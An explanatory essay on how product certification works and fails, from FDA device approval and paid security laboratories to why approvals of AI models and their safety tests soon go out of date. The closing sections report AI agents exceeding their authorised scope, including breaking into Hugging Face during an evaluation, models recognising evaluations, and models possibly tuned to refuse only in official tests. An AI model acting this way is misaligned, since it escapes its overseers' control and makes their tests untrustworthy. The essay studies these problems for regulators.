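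A mistaken belief about approval can have the same effect as a real rule, because manufacturers act on the approval cost they expect. A manufacturer that expects a long review may leave a device unpatched even when approval would cost nothing. Hospitals find this hard to challenge because they depend on the manufacturer for technical advice and may fear being held responsible for an accident. A manufacturer that does not want to pay for testing also has little reason to correct the mistake.

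Testing does delay patches. Mankovich pointed out that a faulty patch could stop a cardiovascular system during a heart procedure, so manufacturers have to test patches on each product before installing them. Some devices also remain in use for 10 to 12 years and cannot run patches written for current operating systems. These problems would remain even if everyone understood the FDA's rules.

FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) exempts most routine patches from advance notice and requires manufacturers to report only the small subset that correct flaws that may endanger health. Some fixes still go through approval. SecurityWeek reported that in August 2017 the FDA approved a security update for pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott had bought.

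Since 29 March 2023, US law has also required applications for new internet-capable devices to include a plan for finding and correcting flaws after sale and a list of the device's software components. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, an older device comes under the law when its maker proposes a change that needs FDA review. This brings older devices up to date, but it also gives makers another reason to avoid changes that need review. To limit the burden, the FDA varies the information it recommends submitting according to the type of change and its effect on security.

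### What happened when the FDA lightened its requirements

Some commentators argue that the 510(k) test itself makes devices less safe. Marginal Revolution's *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022) says manufacturers often avoid the latest technology because using it makes it harder to show that their device is equivalent to an older one. Rogers provides the most direct evidence on this point, from a study of device types that the FDA moved to a lower class.

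Rogers compared changes in patents, new products and injuries for these devices with changes for devices that stayed in their class. If both groups had followed similar trends before the move, a later difference was probably due to the move. Rogers used three comparison groups: devices with similar records, devices that treat similar conditions, and devices that the FDA moved only later. The groups showed no sign of diverging before the move.

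The FDA moved twelve kinds of device from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Patents and new product submissions for these devices rose by at least 140 per cent, whichever comparison group was used. The number of companies submitting a device for the first time rose by 600 per cent, but from a base of only about one company every ten years for each kind of device. Companies with the least experience of FDA approval increased their submissions by about 850 per cent, and the most experienced by about 50 per cent. We would expect this from the pump example, since a large approval cost matters most to a firm with few products and no regulatory staff.

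Moving devices from Class II to Class I, which usually ends premarket review, had a smaller effect on new technology. Patents rose by 62 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant with Rogers's preferred comparison group. Prices of medical procedures using the devices fell by 32 per cent.

After devices moved from Class III to Class II, Rogers found no consistent change in serious injuries, but the preferred comparison suggested a sizeable rise in hospitalisations. After devices moved from Class II to Class I, reports of hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71 per cent relative to what Rogers would have expected without the change. Deaths also appeared to fall, though they were already rare.

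Rogers attributes the improvement mainly to lawsuits. While a device was in Class II, its maker could often defend itself in court by showing that it had complied with FDA rules. The maker lost this defence when the device moved to Class I, so an injury could cost the company more. Injuries fell most for devices made by large companies, which cannot easily escape damages through bankruptcy. In 2015 the FDA lightened the rules for another group of devices whose makers had no such defence to lose, and those devices did not become safer. This counts against the explanation that devices became safer because makers were free to use newer technology.

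The FDA chose lighter rules for device types that it already considered relatively safe for their class, so the same change might have worse effects on other types. Most of the injury figures are raw counts, which depend on how often doctors use a device. Rogers could adjust the counts for usage in only 15 of the device types that moved to Class I, and the results for those were similar.

The age of the device type also mattered. Rogers estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II begins to improve safety only once that type has existed for about 30 years, and moving it from Class II to Class I only after about 63. For newer and riskier devices, a costly review may uncover unknown dangers. LSE describes a study of cardiac stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, in which economists weighed the value of that information against later market entry and fewer products.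 The United States required a large randomised trial before a stent went on sale, while European regulators often accepted laboratory tests or a small trial with no control group.

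## Who pays the evaluator, and whether certified products are safer

A costly review can uncover unknown dangers only if the evaluator searches thoroughly and reports what it finds. Under both FIPS 140 and Common Criteria, the product's maker chooses the laboratory and pays its fees, so a laboratory that fails many products may lose customers to one that fails few.

A laboratory that fails a bad product loses future fees *F*. If it passes the product, there is a chance *q* that somebody later finds out and the laboratory suffers a penalty *P*. A laboratory that cares only about money therefore passes the product whenever *F* is greater than *qP*. Most laboratories presumably care about doing good work too, but they still face this financial incentive. A regulator can lower *F* by not letting the maker choose the laboratory, raise *q* by rechecking results, and raise *P* by penalising false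 ones.

### How makers shop for a lenient evaluator

Anderson describes such shopping in *Assurance and Sustainability*. After the European ITSEC scheme let vendors arrange their own evaluations, vendors looked for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish soonest. A government could in theory withdraw the licence of a laboratory that cut corners, but Anderson reports that this never happened, which would make *qP* very small.

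Common Criteria also lets makers choose which country evaluates their product, because its members recognise each other's certificates. Practitioners generally consider German evaluations almost impossibly difficult and Dutch ones less so, while Spain and Hungary let their laboratories be lenient. A German evaluation may cost three times as much as a Hungarian one. According to Anderson, nobody inside the system can discuss these differences publicly without causing a diplomatic incident, so nobody can fix the problem. The ranking is based on reputation, and Anderson gives no pass rates to support it.

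A maker can also get an easier test by narrowing what the laboratory examines. For example, the maker may submit the code that starts a device and leave out most of the operating system. Janovsky and colleagues cite a network camera that was certified on the assumption that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the camera's local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the network interface.

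Established makers sometimes want stricter tests when the burden falls on their competitors. Smartcard makers have pressed laboratories to hold all cryptographic products to the highest level of vulnerability assessment. In practice, firms must develop these products on computers cut off from the internet, which is a serious inconvenience for those that rely on online programming tools. Anderson thinks this isolation would not stop a capable attacker and that the real purpose of the demand is to keep other kinds of product out of the smartcard makers' markets.

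Competition between evaluators does not always lower standards. Anderson draws on a 2006 model by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole. In the model, a maker picks a certifier, the certifier may demand changes, and customers then decide whether to buy. Usually the maker seeks a single endorsement and resists improving the product. But competition can raise quality if the certifier cares more about users than the makers do, or if the makers have little bargaining power, like students applying to elite universities.

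Anderson's example of a more honest evaluator is Bitsight, which scans the internet for unpatched servers and other visible weaknesses and gives each firm a security rating. Insurers rely heavily on these ratings, so Bitsight has a reason to keep them better than a competitor's. But the ratings have also made some firms less willing to sponsor hacking contests for schools, because a deliberately vulnerable practice machine can cut the sponsor's rating by more than 10 per cent.

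### How a certificate shifts blame

Some buyers want a certificate mainly as protection against lawsuits, so they may not punish lenient laboratories by ignoring their certificates. Suppose a criminal exploits a weakness in a bank's certified security device to rob a customer, and the customer sues. The bank argues that it followed industry standards and so was not negligent. An independent laboratory's approval of the device strengthens this argument.

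The certificate is then valuable to the bank even if the device is weak. The maker does only as much work as the laboratory demands, and laboratories compete to demand less. The customer bears the loss but had no say in choosing the device or the laboratory. Anderson calls such a laboratory a liability shield. The payment card brands eventually set up PCI to take over the certifier's role, but Anderson thinks its standards also protect banks more than merchants.

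A compliance defence can be reasonable, since a firm that follows a sound standard has a fair claim to have been careful. But it does harm when it shields the firm from liability for risks that the standard does not adequately address. Rogers found that some medical devices became safer after their makers lost such a defence, which suggests that the harm can be substantial.

Anderson also reports that almost all large security breaches happen at firms certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Anderson's explanation, that auditors have to rely on what firms tell them, is plausible, but the breach record is weak evidence for it. Large firms are probably both more likely to hold the certificate and more attractive to attackers, so certified firms would suffer most of the large breaches even if the audits did some good.

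### A privacy seal that attracted worse websites

TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year, provides better evidence of what lenient certification can do. It relied mainly on the sites' own accounts of their practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal, using TRUSTe's membership list from January 2006 and an internet provider's list of about half a million popular sites.

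Edelman measured untrustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited and tested websites. The software entered a different email address in every web form and counted the messages each address received. It used a separate virtual computer to install each program a site offered, then scanned for spyware. It also checked for excessive pop-up advertisements, scams, attacks on the visitor's browser and links to other bad sites.

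| | With TRUSTe seal | Without TRUSTe seal |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy sites | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

A seal should make a visitor more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In these figures, about 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

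TRUSTe's members were still less trustworthy than other sites when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or email sign-up forms and adjusted for each site's popularity. Edelman made this comparison in case members had done worse because they ran more complicated sites, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways. Edelman attributes the difference to adverse selection, in which the sites with the most to hide have the strongest reason to buy a cheap sign of honesty. TRUSTe had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

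The membership also seems to have got worse over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had no record of the sites' past behaviour, so this comparison assumes that a site that was bad in 2006 had always been bad.

TRUSTe objected that Edelman had not explained the assumptions behind the study. It argued that an accreditation programme errs towards trusting companies, while SiteAdvisor sometimes errs the other way. It also said that two of the four bad sites Edelman had named were no longer in the programme and that a third had appeared on its list because of a database error. Edelman disclosed that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

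The objection about the measure is partly right, because a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. The study therefore does not show that TRUSTe misapplied its rules. But visitors probably took the seal as a sign of general good conduct, and for that purpose it was misleading.

A stricter seal from BBBOnLine, a programme of the Better Business Bureau, appeared to do better. Applicants had to belong to a local branch and undergo a more detailed evaluation, and only 3 of the 287 sites with this seal were untrustworthy. But three sites are too few to prove much. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate suggested that those with the seal were less trustworthy, and neither result was statistically significant. The stricter review was also slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog when Edelman studied it. It later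 stopped accepting new applicants.

### The Gujarat audit trial

Edelman could only observe which sites bought a seal. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment that changed how evaluators were chosen and paid. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a 1996 court order requires certain factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year to measure its air and water pollution.

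The scheme's written rules were strict. Auditors had to be recertified every two years and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban those who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

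The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each factory an auditor, and the factory could not choose another.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
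- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees an audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining factories kept the ordinary system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of these factories, without warning the auditors or basing their pay on the results. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with independent measurements under both systems.

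| Result near the end of the second year | Ordinary audits | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particle readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the legal limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent back-checks put the figure at 59 per cent. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it. The back-check readings did not, as they would have if factories were controlling their pollution only as much as the law requires, so the auditors must have invented many of theirs.

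The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories whether or not they had submitted a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

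The average depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those factories had records of breaking the rules and their other samples were also far above average.

The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme violations. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off a factory's electricity, in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent where it was under one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed factories' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

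The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, higher fees and back-checks, because every factory under the new system received them together. Bonuses for accuracy began a year later, which provides some separate evidence of their effect. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories when the bonuses started, but something else could have changed at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the main comparison. A recent back-check also seemed to make auditors more accurate in their ordinary work, though Duflo and colleagues regard that result as tentative.

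They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could keep a higher fee and still invent readings if there were no back-checks, and those known for leniency would still attract customers if auditors were not assigned at random. A regulator that adopted only one part, whether for factories, encryption products or AI models, could not count on the same result.

The researchers estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. The trial lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have learned to collude with the people who checked them.

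Back-checks work well for pollution readings because a second engineer can repeat the measurement with the same instruments. They could also reveal that a security laboratory had skipped a required test. But if a laboratory runs every test honestly and still misses a flaw, another laboratory using the same methods will probably miss it too.

### Known flaws in certified products

The sec-certs project offers the broadest evidence on whether more demanding evaluations go with safer products. Janovsky and colleagues compared Common Criteria certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists the product versions affected by each known flaw. Their program matched the two as follows:

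1. It extracted the maker, name and version of each certified product.
2. It looked in the database for products from the same maker with the same main version numbers.
3. It compared the product names by counting how many letters it would have to insert or delete to turn one into the other. If the names were close enough, it treated the certified product as affected by every flaw listed for that database entry.

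Two of the researchers checked the results for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89 per cent of the matches were correct. The program found known flaws in 88 products with active certificates and 274 with archived ones. These are small shares of the total, but the program could match only 684 certificates to any database entry, and about half of those had at least one flaw, so the true number of affected products is probably higher than 362.

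About 41 per cent of the flaws were already public when the product received its certificate. The public documents do not list every patch, so some makers may have repaired these flaws before the evaluation, but that does not explain every case. The researchers read 25 reports on updates to certified products. One update corrected three flaws three years after certification, although all three had been public before the product was certified. Another left a vulnerable feature in the product, with instructions to keep it switched off.

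The researchers then asked whether products that met more demanding requirements had fewer or less serious flaws while their certificates were valid. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is negative if higher levels of a requirement go with fewer or less serious flaws. For seven of the nine requirements they examined, higher levels went with fewer flaws, but the correlations were close to zero.

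The results for severity were better. Six requirements went with less severe flaws on average, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.35:

- a fuller specification of what the product does;
- wider coverage in the maker's own tests;
- independent testing;
- a more thorough search for vulnerabilities;
- better control over changes to the product;
- control over more of the product's parts and documents.

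Products with higher overall assurance levels also tended to have less severe flaws, but not fewer of them. Janovsky and colleagues call the severity results strong, but each requirement accounts for only about 6 to 12 per cent of the variation in severity rankings, as measured by the squared correlation.

This is still evidence for certification, and it suggests that testing and careful change control may be worth more than some other requirements. But it does not prove that evaluations made the products safer. A maker that pays for a demanding evaluation may already have better engineers. Simple products are easier to evaluate thoroughly and less likely to contain a disastrous mistake. A conscientious maker might also report many minor flaws, which would lower the average severity without making the product safer.

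The study did not compare certified products with similar uncertified ones either. But it found that the most common types of flaw in certified products were much the same as in open-source software, with memory errors and poor input checking near the top. This gives no sign that evaluators eliminate particular kinds of mistake, but it doesn't show how often the mistakes occur.

Janovsky and colleagues left smartcards out of these correlations because the industry rarely reports flaws to the database. They had found only two distinct flaws in all certified smartcards. Smartcards and similar chips go through some of the most demanding evaluations, so the study provides little evidence about the products laboratories spend the most effort on.

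### What laboratories missed in Infineon's chips

Two flaws in chips made by the German company Infineon help fill this gap. Researchers published the first, known as ROCA, in 2017, and two of them later worked on sec-certs. Infineon's software created RSA keys with a statistical pattern that made some of the keys practical to break. Certified chips with the affected software version date from 2012, so evaluators had missed the flaw for at least five years.

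Certification also did little to help people find out whether they were affected. Estonia's national identity cards contained a vulnerable chip, and the country was about to hold local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online. An Austrian organisation had circulated a warning to European governments in June 2017, but it named two other products and the company that had assembled them, not the chip's maker. The Estonian government learned that its cards were affected only in early September. Janovsky and colleagues later used the references between certificates to link 16 certificates directly to ROCA and find another 119 that referred to them. Not all of those products were necessarily vulnerable.

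*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) revealed a flaw that evaluators had missed for much longer. It affected ECDSA, the signing method in the 2019 YubiKey case. Anyone who learns the secret nonce used in a single ECDSA signature can calculate the private key. To make a signature, the chip has to compute the inverse of the nonce, and Infineon's software did this through a series of divisions whose timing depended on the numbers involved. Roche could measure that timing from the chip's electromagnetic emissions, work out the nonce and recover the key.

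An attacker would need a few minutes with the device, expensive equipment and considerable skill. The attack worked on a YubiKey 5, and Roche concluded that all YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than version 5.7 were vulnerable. Owners were still safer logging in with one of these keys than without one, because the keys still protected against fake login pages. Some products with an affected chip were not vulnerable, including Germany's online identity card, according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*.

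Roche estimates that the flaw existed for 14 years and went undetected in about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. The chips also went through almost 30 reviews of smaller changes, according to a passage from the paper quoted by a reader of Schneier's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024). The reader thought this undermined trust in the evaluation process as well as in Infineon.

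If each of 80 independent evaluations had a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it is less than 2 per cent (0.95<sup>80</sup>). Even if each had only a 1 per cent chance, it is more likely than not that at least one would have found it. Either the flaw was extremely hard to find or, more plausibly, the evaluations were not independent. They examined versions of the same software, German authorities issued most of the certificates, and evaluators may have relied on earlier results. More evaluations of this kind do little good, but a team with different methods might have found the flaw much sooner.

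The evaluators have a defence. Other researchers had considered this way of computing an inverse safe because nobody had published an attack on it, and Roche believes EUCLEAK was the first. Roche, a specialist in testing such chips, worked on the problem on and off for two years and gave up once. Laboratories may also have found and removed many other weaknesses before the chips went on sale, but outsiders cannot check this because the laboratories keep their methods and results confidential.

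As with the IBM 4758, nothing suggests that certification caused these flaws or kept them in place. Roche does mention that certification delays leave makers selling chips that can look outdated, which comes closer to lock-in. An older chip is not necessarily less secure, since makers keep these chips simple to give attackers fewer ways in. But reusing old software carries its undiscovered flaws into each new product.

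### Selection in insurance figures

Certifying basic precautions may be more likely to work, because the evaluator does not need to find an unknown flaw. The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme, for example, covers only fundamental security measures. For a basic certificate, which cost £300 when Anderson described it, the firm assesses itself and an outside body validates the answers. The government requires the certificate from contractors that supply IT services or handle personal information.

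Insurance claims are one way to judge a certification scheme such as Cyber Essentials, because they record actual losses and insurers have a financial interest in knowing which customers are risky. If certified firms make fewer claims, certification may be making them safer, but the difference could also reflect which firms choose to apply.

Suppose that half of all firms are careful and have a 1 per cent chance of making a claim each year, while the rest are careless and have a 5 per cent chance. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the careful firms get a certificate but only 10 per cent of the careless ones do, and that certification does not change how any firm behaves. About 1.6 per cent of certified firms will then make a claim each year, compared with about 3.8 per cent of uncertified firms. An insurer would see a claim rate 58 per cent lower among certified firms, even though certification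 had not prevented any claims.

This kind of selection is a realistic concern. The government designed Cyber Essentials for small and medium-sized firms, but Anderson reports that the first to be certified were large firms, such as banks and phone companies, that wanted more proof of their diligence. These firms probably already had security staff.

Comparing the same firms before and after certification would remove some of this bias, though a firm might apply just as it was improving its security for other reasons. Contractors that got certified only because the government began to require it would be a better group to study, since they did not choose the timing. Better still, the government could offer free certification to randomly chosen firms and compare their later claims with those of firms not offered it.

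## Why an approval of an AI model soon goes out of date

Comparisons between certified and uncertified products only make sense if it is clear what the certificate covers. For an AI product such as a chatbot, a regulator would have to choose among at least five things:

- the weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds;
- the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation;
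- the safety filters, separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them;
- the tools the model can use, such as a web browser or a program that runs code;
- the developer's procedures for training, testing and changing all of these.

### One set of weights, two products

In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. A small number of vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5. Everyone else could use Claude Fable 5, which has extra filters for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), when a cybersecurity filter detects a risky request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the company's tests, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 at tasks such as writing code to exploit software flaws, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8.

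If a certificate covered only the weights, both products would be certified, and Anthropic could remove Fable 5's filters without losing the certificate. Banks had a similar problem with the IBM 4758, whose evaluation did not cover the software that contained the security hole.

Safeguards outside a model's weights can greatly change the result of a safety test. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, gives failure rates for an internal test of how safely models operate a computer. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a failure rate of 22.0 per cent on its own and 4.3 per cent with Auto-review, a safeguard that can refuse a model's actions. For GPT-6 Astra, Auto-review reduced the rate only from 2.4 to 1.8 per cent. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a safeguard will have the same effect on the next model as it had on the last.

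A certificate for the whole product would cover the safeguards, but it would keep lapsing. Within two days of publishing the system card, Anthropic had changed how one of Fable 5's new filters worked. It had also found that the new model did worse than earlier ones in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely addressed this by editing claude.ai's system prompt. Under a rule like FIPS 140's, either change would have voided the certificate.

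Such edits take little effort. In the lock-in inequality, *c* is then close to zero, so a developer makes the change only if the benefit *b* exceeds the certification burden *r*. Many small safety improvements would not be worth making. Important ones would go ahead but arrive late. By the exposure formula for patches, a product with one new flaw a month and a month's wait for each approval would have a known, unpatched flaw 63 per cent of the time.

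Other companies also build products on a developer's weights, with their own prompts and tools. An edit to the claude.ai prompt would presumably not affect those products, so a certificate for claude.ai would provide little information about them. OpenAI warns that even its own test results may differ slightly from what ChatGPT users get, because the system prompts and tools are different.

A certificate for the developer's procedures could remain valid after routine changes, much as EUCC's approved patch procedures do. But procedures protect users only if people follow them. In May 2025, somebody made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, that directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but admitted in a statement published by VentureBeat that this change had bypassed the process.

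### How fast AI tests wear out

An approval also depends on the tests behind it, which can soon become too easy for new models. FrontierMath, a mathematics test from the research group Epoch AI, has a top tier for its hardest problems. When that tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private in a revised version, or 97.6 per cent.

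Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath problems. In the top tier, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. These errors cannot explain most of the rise in scores. Even if the best model at launch had really solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored only about 35 per cent on the new version. But a regulator that had set a pass mark on the original test would have been relying on many faulty questions.

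Epoch already has a harder test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), made up of 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3 per cent of them on a budget of $300 per problem.

SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, lost its value in a different way. It has 500 problems from real open-source projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI published it in August 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed. About 59 per cent of them had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. All the leading models that OpenAI checked had also seen some of the problems or solutions in training.

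OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July, so the recommendation lasted less than five months. By comparison, the US headlamp law cited a test that was already five years old when the law took effect.

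Other AI tests have similar problems, though it is hard to say how many. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 widely used tests of language models and found that 29 were highly saturated, meaning that they could no longer reliably tell the best models apart. They compared the best score, *s*<sub>1</sub>, with the fifth best, *s*<sub>5</sub>:

*R* = (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>5</sub>)/*SE*

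*SE* is the standard error of the difference, which estimates how far apart the two scores might be by chance. The saturation index is e<sup>−*R*²</sup>, which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the standard error. A test counts as highly saturated when its index is 0.7 or above.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. To stop very large tests from dominating, they treated a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. Suppose the top five models score between 92 and 96 per cent on a test with 400 questions. The index is then 0.75, which is high, but it would be less than 0.01 if all 400 questions counted. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question, only 18 per cent of the tests stayed in the same saturation category, although their ranking changed little. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly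 half of tests are saturated.

### How a published test becomes a training target

Developers train models on text from the internet, so once somebody posts a test there, the questions and answers can end up in the training data. Suppose a model can genuinely solve a share *g* of the questions and has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the rest. It will score

*g* + (1 − *g*)*m*

If *g* is 60 per cent and *m* is 25 per cent, the score is 70 per cent. The developer may have done nothing dishonest, but ten of those points don't measure how well the model will do on new problems.

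OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

A developer can also tailor a model to a test without training on its questions, for example by producing several versions and releasing the one with the best score. If permission to sell depended on the score, developers would have a stronger reason to do this. A model might then refuse the dangerous requests in an official test but answer the same requests when they are reworded.

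There is little evidence that the obvious defence, keeping the questions secret, works. Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests were about as saturated as public ones, but their sample contained only four private tests. Epoch AI could make a more direct comparison because OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private problems then in the top tier. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's model solved 25 per cent of the problems the company could see and 55 per cent of those it could not. The difference was not statistically significant, and there was no sign that access had helped. Secret tests also create a problem for regulation, because makers need to know what they must do to pass. NHTSA insisted on an objective headlamp test for this reason.

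*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. Scoring a model's visible reasoning could make the problem worse by rewarding reasoning that only looks safe.

### Whether safety tests age too

FrontierMath and SWE-bench measure what a model can do, not whether it is safe. Tests of dangerous capabilities relate to both, and developers use them to decide how much protection a model needs. Some of these tests have also become outdated.

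In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. This argument depended on showing that the model could not replace the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic had to rely mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of its tests of autonomous work were too easy to show the limits of what the model could do. The lowest available answer to the crucial question was a chance of less than 50 per cent within three months. Five employees first gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to ask what they meant.

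METR, an independent evaluator, agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. It agreed partly because of its own tests and partly because people had used the model for months without any credible report of such automation. A regulator deciding before release would not have had the evidence from those months of use.

OpenAI had a similar problem with ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent. OpenAI was concerned the models might have seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a new version from flaws less than three months old. On that version, Sol scored 5.5 per cent and Astra scored 39.0 per cent. The models' familiarity with the older flaws may explain part of the drop, but the new flaws may also have been harder to exploit.

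Developers at least know to take precautions when a model gets a perfect score on a test of dangerous capabilities, but a perfect score on a test of good behaviour is easier to misread. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That may well be a real improvement, but the test cannot show whether the next model is better than Astra. An approval of Sol before the incident could not have used this test, because OpenAI had not yet written it.

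Few people seem to be responsible for keeping public safety tests up to date. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who develop them. Only one regularly updated a published test, and that developer estimated an expiry date for each set of questions. The others had made no updates and planned none, mainly because updates were expensive or they had little incentive. The interviewees who worked in industry based their own safety decisions on user logs, feedback and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, rather than on published tests. Five people, recruited largely through the researchers' contacts, cannot represent the field, but a regulator that adopted a public safety test would be wise to ask who maintains it.

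A regulator would also need to ask how precise the test is. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles about AI tests, and only 16 per cent of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without such estimates, a regulator can't tell whether a model that narrowly passed is any safer than one that narrowly failed.

### Where the comparison with cryptography breaks down

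Laboratories can check much of a cryptographic module's work against an exact specification, because a standard cipher has only one correct output for a given key and block of data. Nobody has written an equivalent specification for a safe AI model. A developer of a mental-health test told Li and colleagues that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm, and needed repeated training sessions and several rounds of labelling to reach enough agreement. Another interviewee thought some disagreement was legitimate, because people in different parts of the world have different ideas of a harmful stereotype. Early AI rules are therefore more likely to be wrong than rules for encryption, so it is more important that regulators can change them.

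It is also harder to know which tests to repeat after an AI model changes. A FIPS 140 laboratory can often identify the code that changed and concentrate on that, but retraining can alter a model's behaviour in unintended ways. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Misbehaviour became less common in five families and more common in four. The increases of 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT were too large to be plausibly due to chance. Approval of one model is therefore poor evidence about its successor, and a scheme that cut retesting to save time could miss a serious increase in misbehaviour.

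But a slow approval process could also keep people on an older version that is easier to misuse. The UK government says that the time its AI Security Institute needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, although testers could still get past every system's protections in some way.

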